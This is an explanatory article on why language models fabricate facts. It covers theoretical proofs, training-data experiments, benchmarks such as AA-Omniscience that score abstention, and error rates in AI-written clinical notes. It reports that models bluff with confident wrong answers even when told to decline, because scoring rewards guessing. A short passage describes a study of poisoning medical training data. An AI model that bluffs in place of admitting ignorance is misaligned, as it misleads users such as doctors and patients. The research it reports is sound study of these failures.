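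Even for arbitrary facts, a system can avoid error by declining to answer. Kalai and colleagues describe one that consists of a database of questions and answers plus a calculator. It answers questions in the database, such as the chemical symbol for gold, and calculations such as 3 + 8. It replies "I don't know" to everything else, so it never hallucinates. This is consistent with their inequality because the system is badly calibrated as a model of text, since real text is not mostly "I don't know". They therefore claim that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, which have been pretrained but not post-trained. They attribute its persistence after post-training largely to tests that give no credit for admitting ignorance.

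### Proofs that every model must err

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli reached a broader conclusion without statistics in *Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024). They argued that every language model must hallucinate because it is a computer program. Their method is diagonalisation, which Georg Cantor used in the nineteenth century to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (2025) illustrates it with a table that has a row for every model and a column for every question. The correct answer to question 0 is defined as something other than model 0's output, the correct answer to question 1 as something other than model 1's output, and so on down the diagonal. Every model in the table is therefore wrong at least once.

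The proof is valid, but the "truth" in it is an artificial function built to defeat the models, and nothing in the argument connects that function to birthdays, drugs or court cases. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) nonetheless treats the theorem as a reason for regulation and for managing hallucination instead of trying to eliminate it. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that the errors extend to infinitely many inputs and calls hallucination "pervasive rather than exceptional".

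Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, reject that last step. They accept the theorem and strengthen it by showing that there is a single set of correct answers for which every possible program gives wrong answers on infinitely many inputs. But an infinite set of inputs can have a tiny probability. Suppose someone picks a whole number at random, with probability 1/2 for 0, 1/4 for 1, 1/8 for 2 and so on. Infinitely many numbers are 20 or larger, yet the chance of picking a number that large is less than one in a million.

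Suzuki and colleagues then prove that, with enough correct training data, some learning method brings the probability of hallucination arbitrarily close to zero, whatever the correct answers are. Their method, which they do not propose for practical use, is rote memorisation. With enough examples, the training data will contain nearly every question that anyone is likely to ask, and the program looks up the answer. Even for questions of up to 20 characters, written with 26 letters and a space, their formula requires more than 10³⁰ examples. They use the proof to argue that if hallucination is a problem in practice, the cause is the data or the algorithm, not diagonalisation.

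This result is compatible with Kalai and Vempala's theorem, and it does not support the view that more data is the cure. The two theorems agree when the data covers nearly every question that people ask, because hardly any facts then remain unseen and the singleton rate also falls towards zero. Kalai and Vempala's theorem, however, concerns a corpus of realistic size, in which many facts are missing. Suzuki and colleagues set it aside on the ground that its training data differs from the real world, which is not quite accurate, since both theorems draw the training data from the same source as the test. The 10³⁰ examples are a better reason to think that real systems will continue to have many facts missing from their training data, as Kalai and Vempala's theorem assumes.

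*Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (Bowen Xu, 2025, not the Xu of the diagonalisation proof) raises further objections to that proof. Real inputs and outputs have a limited length, so there are only finitely many of them, and a model cannot make infinitely many errors. The proof also allows only one correct answer per question and counts "I don't know" as wrong. Bowen Xu still thinks hallucination is inevitable, because a system that meets new situations has to generalise from past ones and, as the philosopher David Hume argued, no amount of past experience guarantees that the next case will follow the pattern.

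The sources disagree mainly about whether a refusal to answer is a failure. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the 2025 paper for general readers, argues that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* treats a refusal as a different kind of failure, because it shows that the system is incomplete. Bowen Xu does not count "I don't know" as a hallucination, but he objects that a machine that answers only what it has memorised is no better than a database.

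Logicians proved in the 1930s that no program can correctly answer every yes-or-no question of certain kinds, such as whether a given computer program will ever stop running. A system that must say yes or no to all of them will therefore sometimes be wrong. If allowed to abstain, it could avoid every error by never answering, so Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability*, examines how many questions such a system can safely answer in the worst case.

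Imamura shows that, for the usual formal theories of arithmetic, no program can answer yes to every statement the theory proves, answer no to every statement it disproves, and always give an answer. A program that is never wrong must therefore leave unanswered some questions that the theory settles. This limit does not apply to simpler theories such as arithmetic with addition but no multiplication, where a program can in principle settle every question. The theorem gives no estimate of how often a real system would have to decline to answer, which Imamura leaves to experiments.

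## Does more or better data reduce fabrication?

A calibrated model must make some errors about facts that its training data lacks, but that does not settle how much improving the data would help. "Better data" can mean several kinds of change, each of which affects different errors. For example, a developer who wants fewer mistakes about drugs could add more text of every kind, delete pages that give wrong doses, include each correct dose many times, or train the model further on medical journals.

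### More facts for the same model

With ordinary training text, nobody knows exactly which facts a model has seen, so it is hard to tell why an answer is wrong. The fact may have been missing, the model may not have retained it, or the text may have contained a false version. Hron, Culp and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models on the Knowledge Graph*, removed this uncertainty by training models from scratch on Google's Knowledge Graph, a database whose entries each link a subject to an object, such as an album to one of its tracks. Each entry appeared once in the data, with no wrong answers alongside it. To test a model, they gave it the subject and the type of link and counted a hallucination if it completed the entry incorrectly.

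The models had between 3 million and 1.6 billion parameters. On a fixed set of entries, larger models and longer training produced fewer hallucinations. But even the largest model, trained longest on the smallest set (about 6.5 million entries), hallucinated on about 5% of the facts in its training data. Reaching that rate required a model roughly ten times larger than a standard rule recommends for that much text, and therefore about ten times the computing power. It also required at least 20 passes through the data, whereas developers usually make one or a few.

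Every model hallucinated at least 50% of the time on facts held out of the training data. Many of these facts, such as the names of an album's tracks, cannot be inferred from anything else in the database. Very long training eventually made the models worse on held-out facts while improving their recall of the training facts.

With model size and the number of passes fixed, a model trained on ten times as many database entries hallucinated on a larger share of its training facts, because it had more to memorise. Language models usually improve with more text, and Hron and colleagues suggest that ordinary text behaves differently because it repeats itself. Thousands of pages mention that Paris is the capital of France, so extra text brings further copies of old facts as well as new ones, whereas every extra database entry was something new to memorise. Extra text also brings grammar and other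 patterns that a model can learn without memorising each case. The experiment therefore isolates one drawback of adding facts and doesn't predict the net effect of more text on a commercial model. The models were also tiny by current standards, and Hron and colleagues accept that much larger ones might do better on unseen facts.

Lowering the temperature to zero cut the 5% to about 1.5%, but the model also gave fewer of the right answers to questions that had several, such as who wrote a paper. Any model can hallucinate less by making fewer claims. The errors that remained in the larger models were also harder to find. Hron and colleagues trained detectors to pick out hallucinations, and these were worst at separating true from false in the output of the models that hallucinated least.

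### Repeating what the data already contains

A fact may appear often in a corpus because many people wrote it down independently, or because a developer copied the document. Independent repetition indicates that little is missing from the corpus, just as catching many butterflies of each species she found would indicate that the biologist had missed few species. Photocopying her notebook would also give every species in it more than one entry, but she would learn nothing about the species she hasn't caught.

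Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested how repeating facts in training data affects hallucination. They first trained very simple models, which choose each item from the one before it, on facts about films, and varied how often facts recurred. As the share of facts that appeared only once rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate climbed in a roughly straight line from about 0% to about 50%. They then fine-tuned small language models, which means they took models that were already pretrained and trained them further on a narrower collection, in this case 10,000 invented biographies. Again, collections with fewer one-off facts led to fewer hallucinations.

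Miao and Kearns next kept the mix of facts fixed but repeated 5% of the biographies ten times each for the last third of training. The hallucination rate of T5-Small, a small Google model, dropped by about 40%. The repetition made the model overconfident about those biographies, so more of its output was facts it had learned well and less was statements it couldn't identify as true or false. They had deliberately made the model less calibrated, which lowers the minimum error rate in Kalai and Vempala's bound.

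The 40% figure is probably weak evidence about chatbots. T5 has one part that encodes its input and another that generates text, whereas most chatbots, like the older GPT-2, have only the second part. In two versions of GPT-2, copying late in training increased hallucination, copying at the start reduced it by 8% to 10%, and copying at both stages had little or no effect.

Miao and Kearns measured the hallucination rate on biographies that the model wrote freely, about people it picked itself. They also prompted it for specific details, such as a named person's birthday. On that test, the copying left the error rate roughly unchanged, while ordinary training kept reducing it slowly. A model that more often picks people it has accurate information about is little help to a doctor who needs an answer about one particular drug.

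The experiments give developers a reason to reconsider routinely deleting duplicates. They delete duplicates mainly to stop models memorising passages instead of learning general patterns, and Miao and Kearns concede that heavy duplication could harm skills that depend on rules, such as arithmetic. It could also make a model bring up the duplicated facts where they don't belong.

New documents have a less predictable effect than copies, because they supply some missing facts but also introduce new subjects with facts missing. Suppose a developer adds the archive of a local newspaper. It may repeat the mayor's birthday, which already appears two or three times in the training data, and this helps the model retain it. But the archive also mentions hundreds of residents once each, usually without a birthday. The model learns their names and can then invent a birthday for any of them.

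### Which errors cleaning removes

Cleaning the training data works on errors that a model copies from it. If several web pages give the wrong maximum dose of a drug, a model may learn that dose and repeat it, and deleting those pages from the training data removes the cause.

Even a very small amount of false text can do damage. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (Alber et al., 2025) simulated an attacker who plants medical misinformation in The Pile, a popular public collection of training text. According to NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, corrupting as little as 0.001% of the training data significantly raised the risk of medical harm from the resulting models. In a collection of 100 billion tokens, that is one million tokens, about the length of several novels. A filter that catches 99% of false medical text could easily let that much through.

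Terms related to depression, strokes and blood pressure were the most frequent medical terms in The Pile, and names of specific medications were among the rarest, according to the supplement to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*. When a drug is rarely mentioned, the data contains few true statements to counter a false one. Cleaning is therefore presumably most valuable for such drugs, but it is also hardest, because a reviewer has less text to check the claim against. Alber and colleagues proposed checking a model's finished output against a database of established medical relationships, rather than relying on cleaning alone.

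Even perfectly cleaned training data would need cleaning again, because a treatment guideline that was correct when published may be wrong by the time a doctor asks about it.

In the database experiment, the models made errors that cleaning the data could not have prevented. The training data contained no wrong answers, but at best the models still got about 5% of the training facts wrong, and they got at least half of the unseen ones wrong. Similarly, a model can add metformin to the discharge summary of a woman who never took it, even if every summary in its training data was right about its own patient.

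### More medical text

Models trained on medical text can hallucinate more about medicine than general models do. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*, compared 11 general and medical models on seven tasks. Some tasks test reasoning, such as noticing that none of the answers on offer is correct. Others test recall, such as giving a paper's title from its number in PubMed, a database of medical research. The median share of answers without hallucinations was 76.6% for the general models and 51.3% for the medical ones.

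The medical models differed from the others in size, age and post-training as well as training text. Any of these differences could explain the gap, so the comparison doesn't establish that medical text made the models worse. An early version of the study compared medical models derived from Meta's LLaMA, two of them with 13 billion parameters, with newer commercial models from OpenAI and Google, some of which work through a problem at length before they answer. The later comparison included MedGemma, a more recent medical model, but Google built it on versions of Gemma 3 with only 4 and 27 billion parameters.

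Jeong, Mani and colleagues (2024) removed most of these differences in *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*. They paired each of ten medical language models with the general model it was built from, so both had the same size and architecture. They also chose the best prompt for each model separately, because a prompt that suits one model can disadvantage another. The table shows how often the medical model did significantly better or worse than its partner when the prompt included three worked examples. The second row comes from an earlier paper with seven pairs, *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong and Garg, 2024).

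| Comparison | Medical model better | Tie | Medical model worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about clinical notes (Jeong and colleagues) | 26.7% | 16.7% | 56.7% |
| Medical questions (Jeong and Garg) | 12.1% | 49.8% | 38.2% |

Jeong and colleagues also fine-tuned both models in each pair on the questions themselves. The medical models then gained an average of 1.6% in accuracy on questions about medical knowledge, but showed no significant advantage on clinical notes. One likely reason is that the general models had already trained on much of the same medical literature. Another is that most of the added text came from journal articles, which look very different from doctors' hurried notes.

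So size and age don't explain the disappointing results, at least for these models. However, Jeong and colleagues used only questions with a fixed set of answers and scored whether the model chose the right one, so they did not measure how often a model invents a drug or a symptom. Their results show that extra medical text added little usable knowledge. We can only infer that it would not have prevented many fabrications either.

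heise online's *Medicine*, a 2026 news report, describes a more recent study with a similar outcome, in which leading general models outscored specialised medical systems. The researchers suspected that broader training data and faster development mattered more than specialisation. But physicians who assessed the answers found no statistically significant differences in safety, so a higher score did not clearly mean less danger to patients.

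Kim and colleagues also report that 64% to 72% of the remaining hallucinations came from faulty reasoning rather than missing knowledge. If that holds generally, more medical text would leave most of the errors in place. But the share must depend heavily on the task. Physicians in the study annotated the models' answers about published cases, which involved putting events in order, interpreting laboratory results or suggesting a diagnosis. The case reports supplied most of the facts, so the models' errors were more likely to be in reasoning. Kim and colleagues also count any misleading medical content as a hallucination, including a wrong diagnosis based on correct facts. Missing knowledge would probably cause a larger share of the errors if doctors asked about the doses of rare drugs.

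### Teaching a finished model new facts

A hospital could fine-tune a model on questions and answers about facts its training data lacked, such as a revised drug list. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) examined how learning new facts this way affects the facts a model already has. They put each question to Google's PaLM 2-S many times, with different worked examples in the prompt, and classed a fact as unknown if the model never answered correctly. Then they fine-tuned the model on mixtures of known and unknown facts and tested it on other questions, which it had to answer from what it had learned in pretraining.

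The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. As it learned them, it gave more wrong answers to the test questions. A simple formula describes the results well:

accuracy (%) ≈ 36.9 + 7.3k − 8.3n

Here k is the fraction of the fine-tuning set made up of known facts that the model has learned to answer, and n is the same fraction for unknown facts. If the set is half known and half unknown, the formula gives an accuracy of about 40.6% when the model has learned only the known half, and 36.4% when it has learned both.

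Fine-tuning only on facts the model didn't know reduced accuracy the most. Accuracy was 37.5% when Gekhman and colleagues stopped training at the best point, but 25.8% when they continued until the model had learned everything in the set. On facts the original model had reliably known, accuracy fell from 95.6% to 55.8%. Learning where places are could even lead to errors on unrelated kinds of question, such as who founded an organisation.

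Stopping training early or removing the unknown facts prevented most of this, but both remedies also keep the model from learning the new drug list. Gekhman and colleagues also tried replacing the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know". When half the training set was unknown, this raised accuracy on the questions the model answered from 43.0% to 61.8%, and longer training did not reduce it. However, the model answered only 58.7% of the questions, so it answered about 36% of all questions correctly, down from 43%.

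These experiments used a single model, but later work supports their findings. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, repeated the test with Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1, two families of openly available models. In the smallest Qwen model, accuracy on known facts outside the fine-tuning set peaked at 93% and then fell by about 15 percentage points as the model learned 8,000 new facts. Accuracy stayed stable when the set contained only known facts. Gekhman worked on both papers, so the replication is not fully independent. However, *Stick to What You Know* (2026) lists other controlled studies that found the same effect in longer answers and in individual claims.

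The two papers differ on the cause. In 2024, Gekhman and colleagues thought that the model probably learned to give answers it had no basis for. If so, any unknown fact should do similar harm. Kaplan and colleagues tested this by inventing places. After learning that fictional cities with realistic names, such as Bergadena, were in Greece, the model made errors about real cities such as Milan. When the invented names were random codes, the model forgot almost nothing, even after a million new facts. This points to interference, in which a new fact disturbs old facts that the model represents in a similar way, and counts against the idea that the model ran out of room. Drug names often resemble one another, so a new drug list may be especially likely to cause interference. Interference might also explain why some medical models did worse than the general models they came from, although nobody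 tested that in the paired comparisons.

Interference is easier to prevent than a lack of capacity would be. Kaplan and colleagues used self-distillation, which adds a penalty to keep the model's probabilities close to those of an earlier copy of itself. The loss shrank from about 15 points to about 2, and the model learned nearly as many new facts as before. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reports that adding a few known facts late in training also reduces the damage. A hospital could therefore teach a model new facts with much less harm than the 2024 results suggest, by changing how it trains the model rather than the facts themselves.

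### How much of the error data can reach

For questions that ask a model to recall a fact, the overall error rate has two parts:

error rate = m × e_missing + (1 − m) × e_present

Here m is the share of questions whose answers the training data lacks, e_missing is the error rate on those questions, and e_present is the error rate on the rest. If m is 20% and the error rates are the best ones from the database experiment, 50% for e_missing and 5% for e_present, the model is wrong 14% of the time. Enough new text to halve m would lower this to 9.5%, if the model grew enough to retain the extra facts. Perfect recall of everything in the original data would lower it only to 10%.

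More text lowers m, but only for facts that someone has written down and the developer can obtain. Repetition, larger models and longer training lower e_present, and cleaning the data removes the part of e_present that comes from false sources. None of these lowers e_missing much when the fact follows no pattern, because the model can only guess. The formula doesn't cover reasoning errors, which a model can make even when it has every relevant fact.

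No training corpus, however large or clean, includes a record of which drugs a hospital gave a patient this morning, so m is 100% for questions about them. The model has to find the drugs in its input, guess them or decline to name them.

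## Can a model be trained to say it does not know?

The bound applies only to calibrated models, so post-training can in principle teach a model to say it does not know. Yet DeepSeek-V3 guessed at Kalai's birthday even when told to answer only if it knew. Kalai and colleagues attribute much of this guessing to how people grade models.

### Why guessing scores best

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else, including "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, so guessing is the better choice however small p is.

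Suppose a test asks two models for 3,650 birthdays that neither knows. The first model declines every time and scores zero. The second picks dates at random, gets about 10 right and about 3,640 wrong, and scores higher. Kalai and colleagues compare the second model to a student who never leaves an exam question blank. Students learn after they leave school that bluffing has consequences, but developers keep judging models by exams. A developer who picks the highest-scoring version, or who rewards only right answers in post-training, will tend to end up with a model that bluffs.

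In 2025, Kalai and colleagues checked how ten popular benchmarks score the answer "I don't know". Nine of them, including tests of graduate-level science, competition mathematics and software repair, give it no credit. The tenth, WildBench, has a language model rate each reply from 1 to 10, but its instructions suggest that "I don't know" could score lower than a fair reply that contains a hallucination. Several of the ten also use a language model to decide whether an answer is right, so a confident wrong answer may occasionally be marked correct.

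Kalai and colleagues doubt that a few extra hallucination tests would change much, because a model that admits it does not know would still score lower on all the others. Giving the model a search engine does not remove the incentive to guess either, since a guess still scores at least as well as no answer when the search finds nothing useful. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), in which the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis introduces its own test, also argues that scoring without a penalty for errors rewards models and the laboratories that train them for attempting every question. The argument is convincing, but it rests on incentives. A direct test would be to train the same model twice, once with a penalty for errors and once without, and compare how often each version guesses instead of admitting that it does not know.

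### A penalty for wrong answers

Some exams discourage guessing by deducting points for wrong answers, as the American SAT once did and India's engineering entrance exam has done. Kalai and colleagues propose doing the same in tests of language models and stating the rule in every question. Under this rule, the model should answer only if it is more than t confident, where t is a number such as 0.75. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points.

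That penalty makes t the break-even point. A model that is right with probability p can expect

p × 1 − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

points from answering, which is positive only if p is greater than t. For t = 0.75, a wrong answer costs 0.75/0.25, or 3 points (the 2025 paper misprints this as 2). A model that is 80% sure gains 0.2 points on average by answering, and one that is 70% sure loses 0.2. At t = 0.5 the penalty is 1 point, and at t = 0.9 it is 9. Ordinary right-or-wrong grading is the case t = 0, in which errors cost nothing and every guess is worth making.

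Earlier hallucination tests also penalised errors, but most did not state the size of the penalty in the prompt, which left no basis for setting how confident a model should be before it answers. A model that answers when it is 60% confident scores well if an error loses 1 point and badly if it loses 9, so its ranking depends partly on whether its developer guessed the penalty correctly. If the question states a confidence threshold t, the same model can do best at every threshold by declining whenever its chance of being right is below t. Kalai and colleagues call this behavioural calibration. An examiner can check for it by running the same questions at several thresholds and seeing whether the model answers fewer of them, and gets a larger share of those right, as t rises.

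Ideally the penalty would match the harm an error does, but Kalai and colleagues consider that impractical for a public benchmark, because the harm depends on the use and the user. They would accept an arbitrary threshold as long as the instructions state it. A hospital has a better idea of how much harm an error would do, and could set its own threshold.

### How AA-Omniscience counts bluffs

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that Artificial Analysis built to measure knowledge and bluffing separately. The first version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six fields, including health and law. An AI agent wrote the questions from textbooks, official documentation and similar sources, then filtered out ambiguous ones. It also tried them on models from several laboratories to make sure the questions were hard, so error rates on the test are much higher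 than one would expect in everyday use.

The model has to answer from memory, with no documents and no web search. The prompt tells it that declining is better than being wrong, and that it should answer only if it is confident. One question asks for the heating value of a type of coke made from coal, to one decimal place. The right answer is 24.8. A second AI model grades the replies. It would mark 25 as partly right and 28.0 as wrong, and it would mark the question as not attempted if the first model replied that it wasn't certain without checking a table.

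If a model gets c answers right and i wrong out of n questions, then

accuracy = c / n

hallucination rate = i / (n − c)

net score = 100 × (c − i) / n

The hallucination rate indicates how often a model gives a wrong answer when it can't produce the right one. It is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of all replies that were not correct, including partly right answers and refusals. It is easy to mistake for the share of all answers that are wrong. If a model gets 90 of 100 questions right, gets 8 wrong and declines 2, its hallucination rate is 80%. A model that gets 10 right, gets 27 wrong and declines 63 has a rate of only 30%, but its users see more than three times as many false answers.

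In the net score, a wrong answer cancels a right one. This is the penalty for t = 0.5, so a model maximises its score by answering whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong. A model that declined every question would score 0, which in November 2025 would have put it fourth out of the 36 models tested. Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8. GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, was one of the two most accurate models and answered 39% of the questions correctly. But its hallucination rate was 81%, so it gave about 49 wrong answers per 100 questions despite the instruction to decline if unsure.

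Artificial Analysis revised the test in October 2026. Version 1.1 has 3,000 questions. It drops questions that nearly every model had come to answer correctly, adds new ones, and corrects others that were ambiguous or had errors.

### Current models

In December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first on *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Artificial Analysis' scoreboard for the revised test, with an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67. The difference implies about 12 wrong answers per 100 questions, which leaves 9 that it declined or got partly right. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had one of the two lowest hallucination rates, 4%. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) puts the accuracy of a newer Google model, Carbon, at 58%, ten points above Argon's. Argon therefore gets about 48 questions in 100 right and about 2 wrong, and declines or partly answers the other 50.

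The counts below are per 100 questions. The counts of wrong and declined answers, and of Claude Opus 5.5's right answers, are approximate because they were calculated from the published scores with the same kind of arithmetic.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79 | 12 | 9 | about 57% | 67 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 4 to 5 | 37 to 38 | 11% | 54 |
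| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 17 | 50% | 48 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 | 4% | 46 |

Fable answers far more questions correctly than Argon, but it also gives about six times as many wrong answers. When it can't produce the right answer, it gives a wrong one more than half the time instead of saying it does not know. Opus 5.5 does this at a slightly lower rate, but it gives 17 wrong answers to Fable's 12 because there are more questions it can't answer correctly.

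Small differences in these rates mean little. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports a hallucination rate for Argon of 15% on the old questions and 4% on the new ones. Artificial Analysis warns against comparing the two versions, and some of the old "hallucinations" may have been faults in the questions. Rates can also change with the reasoning setting. Carbon's 11% is for high reasoning, and its rate at medium is 4%. The Fable entry may also include some answers from another model. When Artificial Analysis (2026) tested an earlier version, Claude Fable 5, a safety mechanism redirected questions to Claude Opus 4.8 in about 8% of tasks across the company's whole set of tests.

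### Fewer bluffs without more facts

Two of Google's models show how far bluffing can fall while knowledge stays about the same. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports that Gemini 3 Pro had a net score of 13 on the original AA-Omniscience questions and was 14 points more accurate than Grok 4. Grok 4's accuracy was 39%, so Gemini 3 Pro got about 53 questions in 100 right and about 40 wrong. On the same version of the test, Argon got 50 right and 7 or 8 wrong. Argon gave about four-fifths fewer wrong answers, and greater knowledge can't be the reason, because it also got slightly fewer questions right.

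OpenAI published a similar comparison on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Kalai and colleagues report these results for two of its small models:

| Per 100 questions | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 24 | 22 |
| Wrong | 75 | 26 |
| Declined | 1 | 52 |

The older o4-mini scores two points higher when only right answers count, even though it gives nearly three times as many wrong answers.

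Neither comparison isolates the cause, since the models in each pair differ in many ways. Artificial Analysis reports that Argon is much more likely to admit ignorance, but not what Google did to achieve this. A fine-tuning experiment by Gekhman and colleagues provides cleaner evidence. Replacing some training answers with "I don't know" made the model right more often when it did answer, without adding any facts. The large reductions in commercial models probably also come mostly from post-training, although the developers may have combined several methods.

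To decline at the right moment, a model has to estimate whether it can answer, which Kalai and colleagues point out is computationally much easier than finding the answer. In their example, a small model that has learned no Māori can safely decline a question in Māori, whereas one that has learned a little has to estimate whether it has learned enough to answer.

Very small models are therefore among those with the lowest hallucination rates. LFM3-1.7B came third on the December board, with 8%. On the older questions, Artificial Analysis lists MiniCPM5-1B, which has about a billion parameters, as having the lowest rate, 1%. Models of this size can store few facts, so a low rate on its own is a poor reason to choose one. Conversely, Gemini 3 Pro set a record for accuracy, but most of its replies that weren't correct were wrong answers rather than admissions that it didn't know.

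### What declining costs

Argon avoids most false answers partly by not fully answering about half of the questions. Someone who asks for a drug's dose and doesn't get it has to look it up elsewhere. That may be a minor inconvenience with a reference book at hand, but a bigger problem for a patient at home who has nobody else to ask.

Whether the price is worth paying depends on how bad an error is. Charging Fable and Argon different penalties for the wrong answers in the table gives these net scores:

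| Penalty per wrong answer | Confidence needed to answer | Claude Fable 5.2 | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67 | 46 |
| 3 | 75% | 43 | 42 |
| 9 | 90% | −29 | 30 |

Fable is much better than Argon if an error loses as many points as a right answer earns, but much worse if it loses nine times as many. They score the same when an error loses a little over three times as many. However, the models weren't told about any of these penalties in AA-Omniscience. Fable might decline far more often if a question said that an error would lose 9 points, which is why Kalai and colleagues want tests to state the threshold.

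All of these penalties treat every wrong answer alike, so a model is penalized no more for giving a dose ten times too high than for getting a publication year wrong. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that sorting replies into right, wrong and "I don't know" is crude, and that a model can also express doubt by hedging, leaving out a detail or asking a question. For example, "sometime in autumn" would have been a true and fairly useful answer about Kalai's birthday.

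A model can also decline often and still be unreliable when it does answer. The newer OpenAI model declined 52 of 100 questions, but only 22 of its 48 answers (46%) were right. With a 1-point penalty for each wrong answer, it would have scored higher by declining every question. Argon is far more selective, and about 96% of its clearly right or wrong answers are right. The share of questions a model declines is therefore a poor measure of caution unless one also knows how accurate its answers are.

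Scoreboards have begun to reward abstention, as Kalai and colleagues recommended, though not always sensibly. In Artificial Analysis's overall ranking, accuracy on AA-Omniscience now counts for 10%, and the share of non-correct replies in which the model declines or partly answers counts for 5%. With these weights, a model like Argon gains from guessing once it is about 50% confident, while a model like Fable can lose points for another correct answer. If Fable correctly answered one more of the 9 questions that it declines or partly answers, its accuracy would rise from 79% to 80%, but its hallucination rate would rise from 12/21 to 12/20, or from about 57% to 60%. The first change would add 0.10 points to the overall score and the second would subtract 0.14. Another correct answer always raises the net score.

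### From quiz questions to a patient's record

A doctor choosing software to write discharge summaries can't rely on these figures. AA-Omniscience tests only a model's memory, deliberately giving it nothing to read, whereas a discharge summary depends on finding the relevant entries in a long chart and reporting them faithfully. A model that makes up answers to quiz questions might do this very well, since the chart contains the facts, and a model might misread a date or mix up two admissions even if it declines quiz questions it can't answer.

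A model can decline to answer a quiz question, which calls for one fact, but a discharge summary contains dozens of statements that nobody asked for individually. If the chart lists no diabetes drug, the model would have to detect this when it reaches the words "discharged on" and write something other than metformin, even though metformin is the likely continuation. Training it to answer "I don't know" to direct questions doesn't guarantee that it will do so. A model that withholds too much may instead leave out a drug that the chart does list.

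Tests that supply the documents come closer. In a test that Artificial Analysis runs with the legal software company Harvey, models draft legal documents from case files. A draft with a material hallucination gets no credit even if it is otherwise perfect, which discourages needless embellishment. But a draft that lacks a required point also gets no credit, so a model that can't find the point in the files loses nothing by making it up.

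The company's test on medical records, MLCR-AA, has 60 questions about long, fragmented files. Three AI judges vote on each answer, which passes if it is complete and doesn't contradict the record. That standard would catch a wrong dose of a listed drug. It might not catch an answer that says a woman takes metformin when her record never mentions it, because the omission doesn't contradict the claim.

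## How often do clinical systems fabricate?

Published rates of fabrication in clinical text run from about 1% to more than 40%. Much of that spread comes from differences in the unit counted. Some researchers count sentences that contain fabrications, others count whole summaries, and testers in Ontario counted companies whose systems fabricated. The rates also depend on the model, the task and the judges.

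### Checking 12,999 sentences by hand

In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 write clinical notes from transcripts of mock primary-care consultations. They describe the study as the largest manual check of AI-written clinical notes up to that time. All of them worked for Tortus AI, which makes software that writes such notes. They called their testing platform CREOLA, short for Clinical Review of LLMs and AI.

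The study used a June 2023 version of GPT-4 at a temperature of zero and varied the prompt or the steps around the model. Each of the 18 configurations produced 25 notes, for a total of 450. Two doctors compared every note with its transcript, counting hallucinations by sentence in the note and omissions by sentence in the transcript. A senior clinician settled disagreements.

The doctors found hallucinations in 191 of 12,999 note sentences (1.47%) and omissions in 1,712 of 49,590 transcript sentences (3.45%). The notes averaged about 0.4 hallucinations and 3.8 omissions each, so omissions were about nine times as common. The omission percentage is only a little over twice the hallucination percentage because transcripts are much longer than notes.

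An error was "major" if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment when left uncorrected. By that standard, 44% of the hallucinations and 17% of the omissions were major, but there were so many more omissions overall that major omissions outnumbered major hallucinations by 286 to 84. Asgari and colleagues then regraded the major errors with a method from medical-device certification that combines how likely an error is with how bad its consequences could be, from a minor injury to several deaths.

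About 43% of the hallucinations were plain inventions. Another 30% were negations that contradicted the transcript. The rest mixed up topics or gave a cause that nobody had stated. Major hallucinations were most common in the plan, the part of a note that lists next steps for colleagues and patients.

The configurations differed enormously. The table shows the number of errors in 25 notes before and after three changes.

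| Change | Major hallucinations | Major omissions | Minor omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| More detailed template and style rules | 4 → 1 | 24 → 10 | 114 → 74 |
| Extracting a list of facts before writing | 4 → 25 | 24 → 47 | 114 → 188 |
| Successive rules for notes in a fixed data format | 4 → 3 (major and minor together) | 61 → 0 | 130 → 54 |

In the first row, both prompts told the model not to add anything missing from the transcript. The later one replaced a warning that every decision was a matter of life or death with more practical instructions, such as to note which symptoms the patient did not have, list each drug with its dose and frequency, and write "unknown" when the transcript did not give a problem's status. Because these changes were made together, we can't tell which of them helped. In the third row, the model filled in a form that a record system could read, and the improvements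 came from adding style rules and then limiting the headings to four.

In the second row, splitting the transcript into short facts multiplied major hallucinations by six, even though it might seem likely to keep the model close to its source. Presumably some facts lost their context in the split, and the model then had to write the note from those facts.

That one configuration produced 54 of the 191 hallucinations. If its notes were of average length, the rate for the other 17 would be about 1.1%. The 18 configurations also included one in which clinicians wrote the notes and one that deliberately started from a faulty note. So 1.47% is an average across experiments, several of which failed, and not the error rate of any product.

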